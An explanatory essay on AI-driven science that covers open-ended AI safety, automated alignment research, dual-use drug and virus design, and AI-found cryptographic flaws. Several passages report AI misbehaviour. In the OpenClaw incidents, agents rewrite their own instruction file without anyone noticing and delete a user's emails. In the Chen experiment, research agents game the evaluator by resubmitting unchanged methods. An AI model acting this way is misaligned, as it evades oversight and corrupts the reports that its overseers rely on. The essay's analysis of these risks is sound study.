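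In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less wrote code with fewer weaknesses. The study was small and used an early assistant, and it does not show how often a mechanical engineer would approve a faulty manifold.

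Engineers can also be too suspicious. Google's chip designers were slow to trust AlphaChip's layouts even when the measurements favored them. In Google's blind comparison, hiding the source kept engineers from rating a layout lower for being machine-made. But those engineers had final measurements to compare, and the software had already checked the layouts against known requirements. Engineers who are still listing the ways a new part could fail need to know that an optimizer designed it, so that they can look for anything the optimizer's score didn't measure.

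## AI-driven science: when novelty is the goal

Many scientists want AI to produce as many unfamiliar results as possible, whereas an engineer qualifying a new valve treats every unfamiliar feature as a reason for another test. Some researchers are building AI systems whose only goal is to produce unfamiliar results. A safety check on such a system's results this month may not cover what it produces next year. Some results may also be dangerous because they are correct, and confirming them more convincingly can increase the danger.

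### Systems that keep surprising their observers

In *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should deal with the risks of open-ended AI before deploying it. They adopt an existing definition, in which an open-ended system continuously generates artifacts (such as theorems, molecules or computer programs) that are novel and learnable to an observer.

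The formal version depends on how well the observer can predict what comes next. Let L(t, u) be the average error of an observer who has studied everything the system made up to time t and then tries to predict the artifact it will make at time u. The system has to meet two conditions:

novel: for any t < t′, there is a later t* with L(t, t*) > L(t, t′)

learnable: L(t′, t*) < L(t, t*) whenever t < t′ < t*

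Under the first condition, an observer who stops studying will always meet later artifacts that are harder to predict. Under the second, further study always helps. Some made-up errors show both:

| What the observer has studied | Error on artifact 40 | Error on artifact 60 | Error on artifact 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 artifacts | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| First 20 artifacts | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| First 30 artifacts | 1 | 3 | 5 |

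The errors increase along each row, so the system is novel, and decrease down each column, so it is learnable. Television static is not learnable, because watching more of it never helps anyone predict it, and a system that repeats itself is not novel.

Nobody can confirm that a real system meets this definition, because it covers the whole future. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use. They are mainly concerned with agents built on language models, which they place on a continuum between fixed models and fully open-ended ones. Some of these agents keep long-term memories or change their own instructions.

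### Why a safety judgment can expire

Sheth and colleagues define the estimated risk R(t, u) as the average harm that an observer at time t expects from the artifact made at time u. An artifact is acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than a threshold ε. A safety judgment fails to carry over when

R(t, t′) ≤ ε but R(t, t*) > ε for some later t*

Suppose the risk threshold is 0.2. A laboratory estimates a risk of 0.1 for the molecules its system will propose this month and 0.5 for those it will propose in a year. It can approve this month's molecules, but that approval doesn't extend to next year's.

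In this formula, both estimates come from the same observer at the same time, so a laboratory that thought to ask about next year would already know the answer. The formula leaves out a more worrying case, in which the laboratory also estimates 0.1 for next year's molecules and is wrong. The novelty condition makes such mistakes more likely, because the laboratory's predictions get worse as the system moves further from what the laboratory has studied.

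However, the definition does not require later artifacts to be more harmful. A program that composes ever stranger melodies could be novel and learnable forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that alignment (whether a system's behavior matches human values) cannot be derived from novelty and learnability alone. The learnability condition is somewhat reassuring, because an observer who keeps studying the system gets better at predicting what it will do. This supports their advice to evaluate the system continuously instead of once.

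They also cite incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. In one, an agent reportedly set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file guiding its behavior, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Any earlier approval of the agent would not have covered those instructions. In another, an agent lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting a user's emails. That failure was serious, but it came from faulty memory and would have been just as bad in an agent that never produced anything new.

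### Is there a trilemma?

Sheth and colleagues claim that open-ended AI must trade off safety, the novelty of the artifacts it produces and the speed at which it produces them. In their words, "improving performance along any two dimensions necessarily degrades the third". They support this with a triangle diagram and one more example from OpenClaw. Within 60 days of its launch, OpenClaw reportedly had more than 300,000 users and its registry offered more than 5,400 add-on skills, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities.

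This evidence does not establish a trilemma among speed, novelty and safety. It includes no measures of the three that could be plotted against one another, and no comparison of OpenClaw with a registry that grew more slowly. Ordinary software also has security flaws, so the vulnerabilities may not have come from novelty.

A laboratory with a fixed capacity for checking has to choose between speed, novelty and safety. Suppose its reviewers have 200 hours a week, and its system produces 50 artifacts a week that take 4 hours each to check. The reviewers can just keep up. If the system doubles its output, or produces artifacts so unfamiliar that each takes 8 hours to check, half of them will go unchecked.

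But review capacity can grow. If a new tool cut the time for every check to a quarter, the reviewers could handle 100 of the very unfamiliar artifacts a week at 2 hours each. Speed and novelty would both increase, and reviewers would still check every artifact. The stricter scoring in AlphaEvolve's mathematics worked somewhat like this, since it closed loopholes without requiring anyone to read each candidate. So the trade-off is real at any given moment, but "necessarily" is too strong.

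Sheth and colleagues are inconsistent about how to respond to the risks. Early in the paper they write that developers must address them before further development. Later they say they want only to make the trade-offs explicit and to limit exploration where failures could be severe or irreversible, not to constrain open-ended development broadly. Their evidence supports the later, milder position much better. Many failures are acceptable in a program that invents games but not in one that proposes medicines.

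### Why search without a goal?

The usual argument for building a system that looks for novelty instead of good results is that some problems can't be solved by following a specified objective. Sheth and colleagues take this argument from the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman.

Suppose, for example, that a robot in a maze earns points for being close to the exit in a straight line, and there is a dead end right behind the exit wall. The robot will get stuck in the dead end, because every way out first takes it farther from the exit. A robot that earns points for reaching new places will soon leave, and may find the exit by accident. SafeOpt, the cautious search that expands outward from safe settings, can get stuck in front of a dip in performance for a similar reason, although crossing that dip may be dangerous.

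Open-ended search can also make other systems safer. Rainbow Teaming looks for many different prompts that defeat a language model's safeguards, and it would be much less useful if it kept finding the same one. Sheth and colleagues accept this safety benefit as an important argument for open-ended methods.

The drawback of searching for novelty is that most new things are useless. According to Sheth and colleagues, FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a good rule for packing items into bins, even though it had a clear score to guide it. Without a score, operators have less idea of when to expect a valuable result, and someone still has to recognize it.

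### An experiment that required surprise

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), a team at Anthropic and UC Berkeley, tested a search that required novelty but kept its ordinary score. They had AI agents try to correct faults in small language models, with five agents working in parallel on each fault. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and submitted it to a separate evaluator. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance that the method closed. It was averaged over several benchmarks so that it was zero if any benchmark failed to improve.

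The researchers repeated the search with a filter for two of the faults, sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and power seeking (such as covertly acquiring resources). A language model with web access rated how surprising each proposal was, from 1 to 100, and the agents could train only with proposals rated above 60. The researchers then tested the winning methods in Petri, an audit that holds simulated conversations with the model being tested and that the agents had not optimized for.

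| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of best human idea | 36 | 41 |
| Novelty of winner, no filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of winner, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Benchmark score with filter | Better than without | About the same |
| Audit result with filter | Worse than without | Much safer |

The benchmark and audit results differ on where the filter helped. For sycophancy, the benchmark scores favored the surprising method, but they were misleading, since in the audit it was barely better than no training at all. For power seeking, the benchmark scores gave no reason to prefer the surprising method, but in the audit it was far safer than the other method.

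Each filtered search ran only once, so luck may explain some of these differences. Still, the results show that requiring novelty need not reduce the measured score and can lead to a better method than the agents' usual approach. Without a filter, 98 percent of the agents' methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, as did 95 percent of those for power seeking. But the ordinary searches also kept improving as their ideas became slightly less varied, so Chen and colleagues found no general advantage in exploring widely.

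The experiment is not a clean test of the trilemma either. Each rejected proposal used up one of the agent's turns, so the filter increased novelty partly by slowing the search. The experiment also measured the safety of the trained models, not whether the search itself did anything harmful.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. One of these agents reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which is a fair description of the optimizer's curse. No cheating attempt became a reported result. Partly to keep the work honest, the researchers made each agent write a short paper explaining its method before training, and froze the paper so that the agent couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the result. The papers were also meant to help people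 understand the methods, because the agents produced far more methods than anyone could check by rerunning them.

### More ideas than anyone can test

The same imbalance could arise in any science. If AI makes it much quicker to propose hypotheses but not to test them, untested hypotheses will pile up.

A backlog can help by giving scientists more to choose from, but a longer list helps little if the evaluator is poor. For example, the unfamiliar designs in the earlier thousand-design example have true values with a standard deviation of 1, but their scores have errors of 2.

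| Candidates | Typical error in score | Best score | Average true value of best scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Scoring ten times as many candidates raises the best score by 1.6, but it raises the true value of the top-scoring candidate by only about 0.3. Halving the scoring error raises that true value more, even though it lowers the best score. A laboratory that judged its progress by its best scores would therefore spend its money on more candidates instead of more accurate tests. If these numbers are at all typical, many laboratories would now gain more from better tests than from a better generator of ideas.

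Dale, Kazeev and colleagues (2025), in *AI4X Roadmap*, hope that self-driving laboratories will help by connecting predictions directly to experiments. This would reduce the backlog of untested predictions. But even when a robot does the experiment quickly, the software can still misinterpret the result, as A-Lab's disputed compounds illustrate.

### Discoveries that are dangerous because they work

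Better testing doesn't help when a discovery works and the danger is that other people could use it to do harm. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) describe an example in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Their company used a generative model to design drugs, and its scoring penalized molecules that another model predicted to be toxic. As an exercise, they changed the scoring to reward toxicity. Within hours, the generative model had proposed thousands of molecules, including known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of them.

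Most of the proposals were only predictions, and the toxicity model could have been badly wrong about the unfamiliar ones. With an ordinary drug candidate, the researchers would have wanted to test the prediction. Here it was better not to, because a test would have required someone to make a suspected poison, and a positive result would have given them a working weapon.

Searches for new materials mostly ignore toxicity. Adding a toxicity predictor to the score would make them safer, but someone could reverse the predictor's sign and use it to search for poisons. The more accurate the predictor is, the more carefully its owners need to control access to it.

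Biologists faced a related problem in September 2025, when King, Driscoll and colleagues used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria (*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*). Of the roughly 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. This is promising for treating infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

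The researchers took their main precautions before the search began. They used models trained without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. They started from a well-studied virus that attacks only bacteria, and tested it on harmless laboratory strains. These steps limited what the search was likely to produce, so the researchers could report the results openly. The precautions don't prevent others from building a model without these restrictions.

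### Two decisions about cryptography

Within a week, Anthropic made opposite decisions about publishing its cryptography research. On November 30, 2026, it published four papers on lattice cryptography, with proofs that a computer can check. On December 5, the company and OpenAI announced that they had found other weaknesses and would keep the methods secret.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, and lattice-based cryptography relies on problems that are hard to solve in grids with hundreds of dimensions. Some lattices have extra algebraic structure, which makes the systems faster but may also help an attacker. NIST, the US standards agency, uses structured lattices in two of its post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Anthropic's most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial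 time, which means its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger.

That sounds fatal, but a slow-growing cost can start from an enormous base. Suppose an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2^(n/2) steps, and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). These formulas are made up, but they show the effect:

| Size n | Steps for old attack | Steps for new attack |
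|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |

The new attack outperforms earlier ones at large enough sizes, but it is impractical at size 256, the size of the components in NIST's two standards. The standards increase security by adding more components instead of using larger ones. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, describes the amount of computation the real attack needs as "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest version of either standard. The cryptographers expect the attack to improve soon, but they don't know whether it will ever become practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

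Much less is public about the second set of findings. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say they each discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so a software patch would not remove them. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

| | Lattice papers | Findings announced on December 5 |
|---|---|---|
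| What is affected | Problems behind some newer standards | Some cryptography now in use, not named |
| Known cost of an attack | Far beyond any computer | Not public |
| Who had early access | Several cryptographers, from November 16 | The US government |
| What the public received | Methods and proofs | A warning to change systems |
| Who can check the claim | Anyone with the skill | Only people with access |

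The two decisions are consistent if the aim is to help defenders more than attackers. Nobody can use the lattice attack today, and the many organizations choosing which post-quantum systems to install can take the attack into account. CIRG recommends continuing the switch, using the highest security level each application can support and making systems easy to replace. Attackers might be able to act on the December findings sooner than defenders could.

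Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, is an earlier example of the same pattern. It described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new way to attack a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was already replacing its old cryptography and could still change its choice of replacements.

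### What a proof settles

The lattice proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For the exact statement the computer checked, an AI system can't earn credit for a wrong proof by sounding convincing, as it might with a human reader.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean gives a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept the statement as meaningful, though no proof of it could pass the check.

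A Lean statement that is true but weaker than the paper's claim is harder to notice, because its proof will pass. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. In about 38 of those cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) makes the same point about the lattice papers, and adds that an algorithm that is faster in theory is not necessarily a practical attack.

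Some attacks can be verified without a formal proof. Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. That test is about as strong as evidence gets, but the code needed to run it is also a working attack.

The same evidence therefore removes one hazard and can increase another. Suppose an AI system suggests 1,000 ways to break a cipher, of which 10 work, and an expert needs a week to test each one. An attacker would need about two years of expert time for every success. Uncertainty about which methods work gives some protection, but publishing a working method with a proof removes it, because the attacker can skip the testing. A proof that an algorithm is fast also normally has to describe the algorithm, so publishing the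 proof reveals the method.

A company can sometimes demonstrate an attack without revealing how it works. For example, if it claimed it could forge signatures, it could ask an outside expert to choose a message, then return that message with a valid forged signature. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published a demonstration of this kind, and even naming the system they attacked would show others where to look.

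### How long a secret has to last

Withholding a method is useful only if defenders act in the meantime. Suppose the owners of a vulnerable system need 12 months to replace it. If the discoverers publish the method today, attackers will have it for all 12 months. If they keep it secret and an attacker has a 5 percent chance each month of finding it independently, attackers will have it for about 3.3 of those months on average.

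But if the secrecy makes the owners complacent and they take 36 months, the average exposure is about 20 months, longer than if the discoverers had published. A warning without the method is meant to avoid both outcomes. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their plans to replace their own systems to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they take the warning seriously.

The 5 percent is a guess, and the true figure may be higher. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and others could too. The joint statement acknowledges that "American labs are not the only research labs". Both companies are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with such attacks. Without these safeguards, anyone with access to a strong enough model might repeat the search, and keeping the original results secret would achieve little.

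Small hints can also reveal a secret. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) describes how Charles Hoskinson, who had received an advance briefing on the lattice work, posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the main paper's title. The fingerprint was meant to hide the title while letting Hoskinson prove later that he had known it. Someone else used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. A title is much easier to guess than an attack, but the incident shows why the companies might not want to say which algorithms are affected or exactly when they found the weaknesses.

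Secrecy also hurts defenders, because a company that can replace only half of its systems this year doesn't know which half to start with. Outsiders can't tell how serious the problem is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on December 2 the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat, but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that day, it found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the weakness will take years to exploit, but nobody without access to the findings can check.

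The companies could release more information without revealing an attack. CIRG asks AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Evidence that a system survived a serious attempt would help people choose a replacement. It would help attackers less, although they would learn which targets to avoid.

Secrecy about a flaw in a cipher can mostly end once its owners have replaced the cipher, although an eavesdropper who recorded old messages could still decrypt them. Harmful discoveries in biology may never become safe to publish. If a program finds a way to make a poison or virus more dangerous and nobody has a treatment, people have no safer alternative to switch to while the discovery is kept secret.
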